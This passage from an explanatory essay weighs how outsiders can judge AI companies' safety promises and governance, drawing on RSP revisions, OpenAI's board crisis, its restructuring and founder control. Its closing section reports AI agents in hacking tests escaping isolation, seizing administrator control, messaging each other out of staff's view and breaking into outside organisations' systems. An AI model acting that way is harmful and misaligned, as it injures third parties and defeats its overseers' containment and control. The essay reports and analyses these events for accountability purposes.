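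|---|---|---|
| Identified it and its direction | 140 | 36% |
| Pointed to it only vaguely, for example by naming a group of commitments that had changed | 134 | 34% |
| Didn't mention it | 118 | 30% |

Under a strict standard, which counts the vague cases as silent, 64% of the changes went unidentified. Under a lenient one, 30% did.

Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. If the 173 new commitments are included, weakenings were 48% of all material changes, so companies were loosening old promises while adding new ones at a similar rate. By the strict standard, companies were silent about 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings, and the share was higher for weakenings in seven of the eight revisions.

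In one of Zhu's examples, Google DeepMind's framework had set a danger threshold at AI that substantially speeds up AI research, "e.g. 2x" the pace of 2020–2024. The revised text dropped the number and compared the pace with "historical rates", while DeepMind described its capability levels as "sharpened" in its announcement. OpenAI had promised to keep enabling outside researchers and governments to examine its models. The next version made this optional, and none of the twelve items in its changelog mentioned the change.

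Zhu doesn't accuse anyone of hiding things. The people who write changelogs may be proudest of what they have just added. Even so, readers get too rosy a picture.

The percentages are approximate, because language models did much of the coding. A Claude model made the first pass through all 710 commitments, Zhu decided the doubtful and disputed cases, and other Claude models repeated parts of the work as a check. No second person coded anything independently, and models from one family may share blind spots. On a sample of 50 commitments, two other Claude models often disagreed with Zhu about whether a company had announced a change fully or only vaguely, and the strict figure depends on that distinction. Their strict rates for the sample were 52% and 55%, compared with Zhu's 58%. The general finding holds, but the difference between 64% and 58% is too small to rely on. Anthropic, which makes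 Claude, was one of the companies studied. Its two revisions in the count scored 56% and 67%, close to the average, so there is no obvious favouritism.

Zhu also had no comparison with other industries. Perhaps banks and airlines revise their safety manuals just as quietly.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Under the policy, if a model reached a certain ability level, such as giving real help with biological weapons, Anthropic had to have matching safeguards in place. Anthropic wrote that the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the safeguards weren't ready, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining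 safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

Williams and Freund report that the 2023 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy let the company loosen its own limits in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. Version 2.0, released in October 2024, widened this exception to cover any case where another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

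In the October 2024 revision, Anthropic also admitted four shortfalls, including the late tests, and extended the interval between tests from three months to six. A more important admission was that some of its tests had omitted basic techniques for drawing out what a model can do, which can make a dangerous model look safe, though Anthropic judged the risk small.

Critics noticed that two of Anthropic's promises had disappeared from version 2.0 without mention in the announcement or the changelog. One was to manage the company's finances so that it could afford a pause. The other was to define the tests for each danger level before training models at the level below. Five months later, in the changelog for version 2.1, Anthropic acknowledged dropping the second.

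In May 2025, version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy changed the company's next tier of security so that it no longer had to stop sophisticated employees from stealing a model's weights. Anthropic described this as a minor revision. About a week later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to need that tier, so on a natural reading of the old text, the company weakened the requirement shortly before it had to meet it. Holden Karnofsky, who led the next rewrite of the policy, has said that staff had disagreed about what the old text required, and that stopping such insiders would have been unrealistic in the time available.

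*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and was a far bigger change. Anthropic dropped its promise to hold back if it couldn't keep risks acceptable. It separated the safety measures it would take whatever its competitors did from those it recommended for the whole industry, and wrote of the second group that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic would adopt stronger safeguards only if other companies did or if it had a clear lead. In exchange, Anthropic promised a public list of safety goals and a report every three to six months on the risks of its models, including some used only inside the company. It kept all its existing safeguards.

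Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons when it announced the change. First, the thresholds had proved blurry. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it couldn't argue strongly that they were safe, but a long laboratory trial hadn't clearly shown that they were dangerous either. Second, governments had moved slowly. Third, one company might not be able to build some of the safeguards for more capable models alone, such as security that could stop the most capable intelligence agencies.

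Version 3.0 adds a form of the slowdown argument from the previous section, that if a careful company paused alone, the least careful companies would set the pace.

Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, gave a less familiar reason. The old rules would have required Anthropic to stop or slow down drastically if it declared that a model had crossed a high threshold. He wrote that this put "an enormous amount of pressure" on staff to find that models hadn't crossed it. He didn't think they had made any unreasonable calls, but he had felt the pressure. His account is believable partly because it is awkward for an employee to admit. It also raises doubts about tests at other companies whose frameworks impose severe consequences for a bad result.

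Some dates fit his account. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed the threshold for doing the work of a junior AI researcher, but said that ruling this out was becoming hard and depended on subjective judgements. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced that threshold with a much higher one. Anthropic had written a report on the model's sabotage risks anyway, so it hadn't used that finding to avoid the work.

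Karnofsky conceded that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic had bound itself to pause, and that "Anthropic is responsible for that". He wrote that he began pushing for the change in February 2025. Three months later, in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. One employee's proposal isn't a company decision, but people who took jobs at Anthropic that year because of the promise would have liked to know it was under review.

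Outside reactions differed more over what consequences Anthropic should face than over the facts. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz, the blogger called thezvi earlier, thanked the company for admitting in advance that it wasn't going to keep its promises. But he said it had broken promises people relied on and had made future agreements between companies and governments harder. Williams and Freund, who work on AI governance, started out negative and warmed to the new version. They had never thought a pause likely, and they preferred an honest statement of limits to a promise Anthropic wouldn't keep. They worried that other companies would copy the retreat without the reports, and that Anthropic would be evaluating itself.

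Williams and Freund also pointed out that if only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic ought to be pushing hard for it. Outsiders can check whether it is, and the evidence so far isn't flattering. In October 2026 a draft bill by Anthropic leaked. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged it not clearly better than passing nothing, given how many state laws it would have overridden, though this is one critic's reading of a draft.

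Anthropic has since moved slightly back toward its old promise. In version 3.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in April 2026, it stated explicitly that it was still free to pause. By July, in version 3.4, it said it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). This pause is narrower than the old promise, which covered training as well as release, but no promise required Anthropic to make it. The pause is evidence against the theory that the company dropped the old promise because it never intended to slow down for anything.

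### Whether Anthropic promised not to push the frontier

The harder dispute is over a promise that Anthropic may never have made. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, reportedly understood that the company had a policy of not advancing the frontier, meaning the best abilities of any available AI. The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen got the same impression from a conversation with Amodei in October 2022. By Gwern's account, Anthropic would build frontier models for safety research but release only second-best ones, to avoid speeding up the race.

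For a while Anthropic acted that way. It trained the first Claude in spring 2022 but held it back, and later explained that it began releasing Claude once the gap between it and the best public models had narrowed. In March 2024 it released Claude 3 Opus, which it said went beyond what other companies' models could do. Its later models have routinely done the same. Critics say Anthropic's leaders misled investors and recruits about what kind of company it was.

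Some Anthropic employees replied that restraint had been a rough priority at the time, never an explicit commitment. Later, another employee objected that critics had quoted people selectively, and claimed to have private information that pointed the other way, which outsiders can't check. Others defended changes of course in general, arguing that AI leaders keep learning things that alter their plans. One participant thought that pushing the frontier had probably been good for the world, but still concluded that the leaders had been either dishonest or negligently bad at predicting their own behaviour. That judgement carries some weight because the person didn't object to the result.

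Two matching memories are weaker evidence than they sound. If Amodei discussed strategy with 30 people and one in ten mistook a hope for a pledge, about three would have believed he made one, and they would be the ones to speak up later. Gwern also wrote after learning of Moskovitz's impression, which may have influenced Gwern's memory. The evidence doesn't establish that anyone lied, but it does support the smaller complaint that Anthropic had a practice of holding back, knew or should have known that backers had taken it seriously, and dropped it without telling them plainly. People who rely on what an executive tells them in private should get it in writing.

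A separate dispute shows how much a written record helps. Until 2024 Anthropic had some departing staff sign agreements not to criticise the company. When this came out, a co-founder said that signatories were free to disclose the agreements, and regretted that some had been "unclear on this point". Neel Nanda, who had signed one, replied that his had explicitly forbidden him to reveal its existence. The written terms contradict the company's description of at least one agreement, which counts against its honesty in a way that memories of conversations don't. Anthropic released people from the agreements, and its policy now promises that no such clause will stop anyone raising safety concerns or disclosing the clause.

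### Broken promise or changed mind

Companies sometimes have good reasons to change course, and a rule against doing so would discourage them from promising anything. Four questions help separate an honest change of mind from a breach.

Did the company give notice while people who relied on the promise could still act? An investor who hears about a change beforehand can object or sell. Giving notice also makes it harder for a company to drop the obligation and keep the reputation, so this question is the most informative of the four.

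When a company drops a promise, readers can check whether it gave a reason and whether that reason was new. Anthropic learned that its thresholds were blurry only by trying to apply them, but it had already anticipated competition, since its 2023 policy included an exception for reckless rivals. And when Anthropic was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, it had added the safeguards anyway. The blurriness therefore explains rewriting the thresholds better than it explains dropping the promise to pause.

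When a company withdraws a promise, it nearly always gains, because nobody bothers to withdraw a promise that is no burden to keep. That gain is a reason to look closely, but it isn't proof of bad faith. A change that costs the company money is good evidence of sincerity.

One check is whether a company that changes a promise acknowledges the old one. The easiest way to do so is to publish a marked-up copy of the old text, known as a redline. Zhu found that only Anthropic does this. It has published redlines for five revisions, but not for version 3.0, the largest revision. Of the 86 material changes in that version, Anthropic's account did not identify 58 by a strict standard and 27 by a lenient one.

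| Change | Notice | Reason | Who gained | Old promise acknowledged | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic tests every six months instead of three (2024) | Only after missing a deadline by three days | Rushed tests are worse tests | Anthropic, and perhaps the quality of the tests | Yes | Changed mind |
| Anthropic drops its pause promise (2026) | Before the promise came due, but a year after the push for change began | Blurry thresholds, slow governments, competition | Anthropic | Mostly, though many smaller changes went unlisted | Changed mind, at a cost to those who relied on it |
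| Anthropic stops holding back its best models (2024) | None that backers recognised | Offered later, in general terms | Anthropic | No, staff deny that it was a promise | Unresolved |
| DeepMind drops the "2x" from its threshold | New text published, change not pointed out | Levels "sharpened" | DeepMind, since a vague threshold is harder to cross | No | Quiet weakening |

People will fill in some of these cells differently, but doing it on paper at least forces them to say which cells they disagree about.

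### What a clean record can prove

Suppose a company has kept all 30 of the promises that anyone has managed to check. If it breaks each promise independently with probability p, the chance of a perfect record is (1 − p)³⁰. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the largest failure rate that the record doesn't rule out with 95% confidence, which is about 9.5%. So the record is compatible with a company that breaks nearly one promise in ten. For n kept promises, the limit is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it also explains the 3,000 trials needed earlier to rule out a failure rate above 0.1%.

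Laplace's correction, used earlier for the industries, gives a best guess rather than an upper limit. It puts the chance that the company will keep its next promise at 31/32, or about 97%. One broken promise in 30 would raise the upper limit on its failure rate only from about 10% to about 15%. A single lapse in a long record is therefore weak evidence of how often a company fails, though a deliberate lie is strong evidence about its honesty.

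Even the 10% is too generous, because it assumes that outsiders would have noticed every failure. If they notice only half, 30 apparently kept promises are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 20%. Anyone who checks only a framework's latest version will also miss the promises dropped from earlier ones.

It also assumes that the promises were equally hard to keep. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building an automated system that would find ways past its biological-weapons safeguards at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists the goal as completed on 6 October, almost three months early, which is a real achievement if the company graded itself fairly. But Karnofsky explained that Anthropic deliberately chose goals it thought it could reach, which partly accounts for its successes, and no goal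 on the list required it to give up a product or let a rival get ahead. Its promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind did require that, but the promise never came due before Anthropic withdrew it, so it adds nothing to n.

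## Judging who can overrule the people in charge

Anthropic could withdraw its promise to pause because nobody outside the company had the power to enforce it. A promise is safer when someone other than the people who made it can enforce it. Outsiders can often check whether anyone has that power by reading the charters and prospectuses that companies file and the agreements with companies that state officials publish, but no similar documents exist for judging a chief executive's character.

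The people in charge can also change. In August 2026 Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, handed its daily operations to Koray Kavukcuoglu, according to Daily Sabah's *DeepMind to be led by Turk as Google shakes up AI division*. People who trusted DeepMind because of Hassabis now have to judge someone most of them know little about.

The job probably attracts ambitious people too. It brings wealth, fame and influence over a technology that its makers call decisive, so the people who fight hardest to get and keep it tend to be those who want these things most. These incentives don't prove anything about a particular executive, but some executives accept the argument. Sam Altman told Bloomberg in June 2023 that nobody should trust one person with AI, and that the OpenAI board's power to fire him was important. Elon Musk said in 2025 that he wanted more control of Tesla, but not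 so much that he couldn't be "thrown out if I go crazy", according to Mint's *How SpaceX’s IPO cements Elon Musk’s grip on the company*.

### Six questions about overseers

Six questions help to judge whether a board, trust or committee could really stop a company's leaders:

1. Who appoints the overseers?
2. Who can remove them?
3. What do the leaders have to tell them?
4. Who pays them, and what do they gain if the company does well?
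5. Have they ever used their power?
6. What happened next?

To stop a bad decision, overseers have to learn of it in time, want to stop it, and get their order carried out. If each step has an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones have, the overseers stop 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, of bad decisions. If their order has only a 20% chance of being carried out, they stop at most 20%, even if they always learn of bad decisions in time and want to stop them.

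Anyone can answer the first four questions mostly from documents, but documents may not show whether oversight works. Whitehead points out in *The IPO wave will enshrine the AI gods’ control over the future* that most of the banks that failed in the global financial crisis met the criteria for good governance on paper. The last two questions are about what overseers have done, and OpenAI has by far the longest record.

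### OpenAI's board fires Sam Altman

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it set up a for-profit business under the nonprofit's control to raise money from investors. The nonprofit's directors chose their own successors, and the independent directors owned no shares in OpenAI. Microsoft had invested billions but had no seat on the board. On paper, few companies have had a board so independent of its investors.

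The board's access to information was weaker. Helen Toner, who was a director when ChatGPT launched, said in 2024 that the board had learned of the launch from Twitter.

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The directors gave the public almost no details. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and any staff who wanted to follow him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. One of them was Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who had voted for the dismissal. Many employees were also about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the deal was unlikely to survive a collapse. Four days after the firing, Altman was back, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*).

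The new board then hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the episode. In March 2024 the firm found that a breakdown in trust, not concerns about AI safety, had led to the dismissal. It also found that the old board had acted within its powers, but in a hurry and without giving Altman a chance to respond, and that his conduct hadn't required his removal. OpenAI published only a summary of the review. The review is weaker evidence than a report from an outside body would have been, because the directors who commissioned it owed their seats to Altman's return, though not all of its findings favored him.

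The board clearly had the legal power to fire the chief executive. That power failed because the board couldn't make anyone work for the next one, and much of an AI company's value is in a few hundred people whom competitors would hire immediately. By contrast, the nuclear industry's self-policing body got rid of several executives at Peach Bottom in 1988. A federal regulator had already shut the plant, so the staff couldn't take the business elsewhere.

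But this is a single, unusual case. With the same correction used for the older industries, one failure in one attempt gives a 1-in-3 chance that a similar dismissal would stick next time, and that estimate could easily be far off. The board had no well-prepared successor and no public explanation, the staff stood to lose a lot of money, and a rich partner was ready to hire everybody. A board that could point to a specific danger might do better. Staff don't always favor moving faster, since more than 1,200 AI workers signed the slowdown statement of July 2026. The episode also doesn't show that the directors were right about Altman, or how the company would have behaved if they had won.

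### Agreements that silenced former staff

Overseers and the public learn a lot from people who have left a company. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had been pressing departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise it or reveal that they had signed. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned, which for some were most of their wealth.

Altman said he hadn't known about the threat to people's shares and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company papers from 2023 that carried his signature and gave OpenAI the power to take the shares back. Executives sign many papers they haven't read, so the signature doesn't prove he lied. If he didn't lie, he overlooked a clause that helped keep former staff from criticising his company. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's shares, and told former employees it wouldn't enforce the agreements.

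Silence from former staff is normally mild good news about a company, because unhappy people tend to talk. But if speaking before 2024 could cost them their savings, they would have been nearly as quiet about a badly run company as about a well-run one, so their silence from those years is almost no evidence either way. Whistleblower laws now protect some disclosures about AI safety even if a contract forbids them.

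### The restructuring of 2025

The dismissal and return also set off OpenAI's effort to change its structure, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its business into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests. The nonprofit would have held shares but lost its absolute control. OpenAI argued that it needed enormous sums and that investors at that scale wanted "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness", according to Engadget's *OpenAI’s new for-profit plan leaves many unanswered questions*.

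Former employees, labour groups, nonprofits and Musk objected. The attorneys general of California and Delaware also had a say, because they supervise charities. In May 2025, after talks with both, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control. The deal closed that October and gave the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, about 26% of the business, worth some $130 billion at the time, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). Its control comes from a special class of shares. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI also signed, includes these conditions:

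- The foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can also remove them.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can order safeguards or halt a release, even if the model is within the company's own risk limits.
- The committee's chair can't be a director of the company, but can attend all its board meetings and receives the information its directors get.
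- The foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or gives up its sole right to appoint directors.

The memorandum calls the foundation's power to appoint directors "sole" but doesn't use the word for its power to remove them, so somebody else may be able to remove them too. The foundation's board can also give up the special shares. And the mission that directors must put first no longer mentions safety, as Fortune found when it compared OpenAI's filings. Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies nonprofit accountability, told the magazine that the change will make it hard to hold the boards accountable for safety. The mission still promises that advanced AI will benefit all of humanity, which implies safety, but a director could argue that delaying a medical breakthrough harms humanity too.

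When the deal closed, one critic, Robert Weissman, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Some evidence emerged in May 2026, when Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, testified that the committee had twice formally asked for models to be delayed, and that its requests for more data had caused other delays. He said that nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed the restructuring, reported this testimony and found it encouraging.

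Kolter was under oath, and a committee with no real power wouldn't have delayed any models. But the public doesn't know which models he meant or how long they were delayed. Two short delays that cost the company little would be weak evidence that the committee could impose a long one while competitors were racing ahead. The 2023 board also met no resistance until it made an expensive decision.

Stokel-Walker explains that OpenAI's own rules leave routine release decisions to Altman or someone he designates. The committee has to step in to stop a release, so it needs to know what is going on. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee, made up of part-time directors, has any staff of its own for overseeing the company. It also couldn't establish whether anyone had told the committee about the containment failures that preceded the escape of OpenAI's agents in the summer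 of 2026.

Most of the people who would have to vote against the company also help to run it. The *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), by another group of campaigners, says that by October 2026 nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sat on the company's board. It adds that Altman holds stakes worth more than $2 billion in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI, and that Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs an OpenAI partner company.

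The foundation itself has a financial stake in OpenAI. By September 2026 its shares were worth close to $200 billion, and it planned to give away at least $1 billion over a year. A safety decision that cut OpenAI's value by 10% would cost the foundation about $20 billion, or 20 years of grants at $1 billion a year. Even a director with no personal investment might hesitate to make that decision.

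The most reassuring appointment came on 9 September 2026, when Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, joined the foundation's board and its safety committee. He wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. A company that wanted a docile committee would have picked someone else. The campaigners call the timing a PR move, since OpenAI faced an uproar over safety and the memorandum's deadline for a second foundation-only director was weeks away. The appointment could be both a PR move and a sign that OpenAI didn't want a docile committee, and Christiano's vote counts the same either way.

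Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar quoted by Stokel-Walker, thinks the deal protects the mission better than OpenAI's earlier proposals did. But she says that with so many directors on both boards, it is "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." She adds that outsiders can't easily tell how well such a company is governed, because it has to disclose so little.

### Musk's lawsuit

Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor, sued it in 2024. He wanted $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal and a reversal of the restructuring. In May 2026 a nine-person jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that he had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims, according to The Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits*. He had three years to sue for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. OpenAI's lawyer called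 the suit "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor", and Musk said he would appeal.

The verdict therefore did not address whether OpenAI's leaders betrayed its charitable purpose. The trial was still useful to outsiders because it produced Kolter's testimony and details of the directors' and executives' outside investments. As with the tobacco companies, a lawsuit brought out facts that nobody had volunteered. Anyone who wants to enforce the 2025 conditions will mostly have to rely on the two attorneys general. California's has shown some interest and is investigating the escape of OpenAI's agents.

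### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, with an unusual overseer called the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust is meant to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company, and it chooses directors through a single special share that pays nothing. Anthropic's seven co-founders jointly control another special share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. At least four of the seven must agree on how to cast those votes, according to Reuters' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, so Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, need two more founders to agree with them.

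Most accounts say that Anthropic's trust elects four of the company's seven directors. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* instead reports that the trust elects three, shareholders (in practice the founders) elect three, and the trust nominates the seventh. Nobody can appoint or remove the seventh without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control. HeadTopics is a weak source because it rewrites other outlets' stories, but Reuters' *Who controls powerful AI?* confirms that Daniela Amodei sits on that committee. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors on the committee, but it exempts companies that a single shareholder controls, and Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over the board.

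If HeadTopics is right, the trust and the founders can each block the other's choice for the tie-breaking seat, and the founders can protect a friendly director already in it. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust can't dismiss Amodei directly. It would need the votes of its own three directors and of either the tie-breaking director or one the founders elected.

Anthropic defends founder control in its prospectus by calling the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Investors can't outvote the founders, so they can't force them to release a model early. The founders have also pledged 80% of their wealth to charity. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, used the sale of Twitter to Musk to explain the value of the public benefit form. Musk's offer was so high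 that Twitter's directors had a duty to shareholders to accept it, even if they had thought him the wrong owner. A public benefit corporation's directors could have weighed other things.

Critics reply that the company has wide leeway to decide what counts as a benefit. Its founders also helped choose the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, called the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He told Stokel-Walker that he had seen nothing in the prospectus that clearly required management to consult the board before releasing a dangerous model.

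The trust has a better claim to financial independence than OpenAI's foundation, because its share has no financial value that a delay could reduce. But there is no public record of it overruling anyone. Management decided on Anthropic's November pause on releases, so the pause is evidence about Amodei and his colleagues, not the trust.

### Founder control at Meta and xAI

Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta through shares with ten votes each. Elon Musk has about 85% of the votes at SpaceX, which merged with his AI company, xAI, before going public in June 2026. Neither man's directors can overrule him for long, because he can replace them.

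SpaceX goes further than Meta. Shareholders can't sue it unless together they own at least 3% of the stock, and they can't bring a class action, Mint reports. At the expected valuation of $1.5 trillion, 3% is $45 billion. Ann Lipton, a law professor at the University of Colorado, said SpaceX was "closing off every possible avenue" for shareholders to have any influence.

SpaceX defends Musk's control by saying he has been the driving force behind its success. Whitehead describes a broader argument for founder control, that ordinary governance is costly and makes companies chase short-term results. This argument has some force on safety, since Zuckerberg could stop training Meta's most powerful models tomorrow and no investor could prevent it. But he could just as easily ignore every warning from his staff, so Meta can't be much more careful than he is. Someone deciding whether to trust Meta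 or xAI has to rely on judging one person's character, which outsiders do badly.

Meta's history isn't encouraging. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle claims over children's safety, after years of resisting activist shareholders' attempts to raise the issue at annual meetings. Most shareholder proposals fail at other companies too, so these might have failed even without founder control.

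### Google DeepMind inside Alphabet

Google DeepMind is a division of a listed company and has no separate owner to protect its mission. DeepMind's founders got Google to promise an ethics board when it bought the company in 2014. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that they had spent years asking for a more independent legal structure, and that Google had ended the talks. Kavukcuoglu reports directly to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, according to DonanımHaber's *Google’da yapay zekanın başına bir Türk geçti*. Pichai answers to Alphabet's board, and Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold roughly half of the votes that elect it.

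Unlike Altman and Amodei, the head of Google DeepMind has a boss who can overrule him at any time. That boss also runs a business selling search advertising, phones and cloud computing, and may care more about a late product than about a remote danger. The best defence of this arrangement is that Alphabet makes huge profits elsewhere, so it can afford to hold back a model. OpenAI, which lost $10.9 billion on its operations in the third quarter of 2026, may not be able to.

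| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta and SpaceX | Alphabet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the overseers? | The foundation's board, which also fills its own seats | The trust and the founders, about half each | The founder, through his votes | Shareholders, with Page and Brin holding about half the votes |
| Who can remove them? | The foundation, perhaps with others | The trust, for its own directors, but the seventh may need the founders' consent | The founder | The same shareholders |
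| What do leaders have to tell them? | All that the company's board gets, plus safety information | No clear rule on model releases | Nothing special on AI | Nothing special on AI |
| Do they gain if the company does well? | The foundation does, and some directors have business ties | The trust doesn't | The founder does, enormously | Page and Brin do |
| Have they used their power? | Yes, in 2023 and in two formal delays | Not publicly | Not publicly | Google overruled DeepMind on independence |
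| What happened next? | Altman returned in four days, and the delays met no pushback | No test yet | No test yet | DeepMind stayed a division |

The board committees that companies promised in the White House Accord of September 2026 will need to pass the same questions.

### What share listings change

SpaceX raised $75 billion in its listing (Ruwitch, 2026, *SpaceX blasts off with a record-breaking $75 billion IPO*). Anthropic's shares began trading in November. In June, OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing, which it has since postponed to 2027 (*OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал*, 2026). In July, OpenAI added the heads of two finance companies, Nubank and BNY, to both its boards (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). Both companies are OpenAI customers.

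Besides the risk warnings, a listed company must publish its accounts and voting rules. Delaware law also lets investors in a listed public benefit corporation sue over how it balances profit and public purpose if they hold shares worth $2 million, a tiny fraction of Anthropic's value. People who own no shares can't sue on those grounds, even if the company's product has injured them.

Going public also tends to entrench whoever already has control. New investors buy on the terms in the prospectus, and the founders who wrote those terms can usually block any change. At Anthropic, the founders keep this power until most of them have gone and their special share disappears. The board will then split into three groups, elected in different years, which makes a hostile takeover harder and a bad board slower to replace.

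It is hard to predict how a stock market listing would affect a crisis like that of November 2023. Employees who can sell shares on any working day have less reason to panic over one cancelled share sale. But if the board of a listed company fired its chief executive, the share price would fall within minutes, and thousands of investors could join Microsoft in opposing the decision.

For OpenAI, the most important question is whether the foundation's special shares will keep all their powers after a stock market listing. Not For Private Gain has asked the company to confirm that they will. If the foundation's board agrees to give up its sole right to appoint directors, California will get 21 days' notice. The memorandum doesn't give the state a veto, so the attorney general would have three weeks to persuade the board or go to court.

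## Revising trust after an incident

A single incident can change how much an outsider trusts a company in a day, even if its charter and voting structure have been the same for years. An incident here is an event in which an AI system or its developer causes harm, or the system escapes its limits. Several came to light in the summer and autumn of 2026, and the best known happened at OpenAI.

In July OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack. It had switched off their usual safeguards to see their full abilities, and it ran them on systems that should have been isolated from the internet. The models got out on 8 July, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without naming a culprit. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data was safe. On 20 July,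 after an alert in its own systems, OpenAI found evidence that its models were the intruders. It told Hugging Face that day and the public on 21 July.

In a technical report published on 26 August, OpenAI described the warnings that had come earlier:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent (a model working on its own) using an improvised message board and saw instances of forbidden internet access.
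- On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to a hacking test, and the people on call advised that the test didn't need to stop.
- On 5 July, after agents had overloaded an internal service until it failed, staff found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. They took it offline and fixed the weaknesses they had found.
- On 7 July the hacking tests resumed, and agents were on the internet the next day.

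OpenAI admitted that, with hindsight, some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response." It added that the leaders responsible for handling incidents hadn't understood at the time that agents were messaging each other, or why it mattered.

Someone revising their trust in a company after an incident should ask who found it, how soon the company told people, whether its first account proved accurate, and whether something similar happened again.

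### Who found it

Hugging Face found the break-in, and OpenAI didn't learn of its own part until a week after the attack ended. This reflects badly on OpenAI's competence, because a company can't stop its models from attacking somebody if it doesn't know they're doing it.

OpenAI's quick admission is weaker evidence of honesty than it looks. Hugging Face had already found the address of one of OpenAI's internal systems in its own investigation, so it would probably have traced the attack to OpenAI before long.

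Anthropic's case was nearly the reverse. On 23 July, after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began searching records of its own hacking tests. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations since April. In the worst case, a model accessed a database holding several hundred rows of a real company's data. Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the break-ins. Anthropic itself had missed them for about three months, and it looked only because a competitor had a scandal. The disclosure is good evidence of Anthropic's honesty, though the delay counts against its competence.

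Some invented numbers illustrate the difference. Suppose an honest company would disclose such an incident 90% of the time, while a dishonest one might disclose it 80% of the time if the victim was about to work it out, but only 10% of the time if nobody was likely to find out. Disclosure then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.1 in the first case and 9 in the second. Someone who was 50% confident in a company's honesty should move to 53% for OpenAI, which was in the first situation, and 90% for Anthropic, which was in the second. The 90% is too high, because OpenAI's announcement had put every developer under scrutiny and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. If those pressures would have made 30% of dishonest companies disclose, the figure is 75%.

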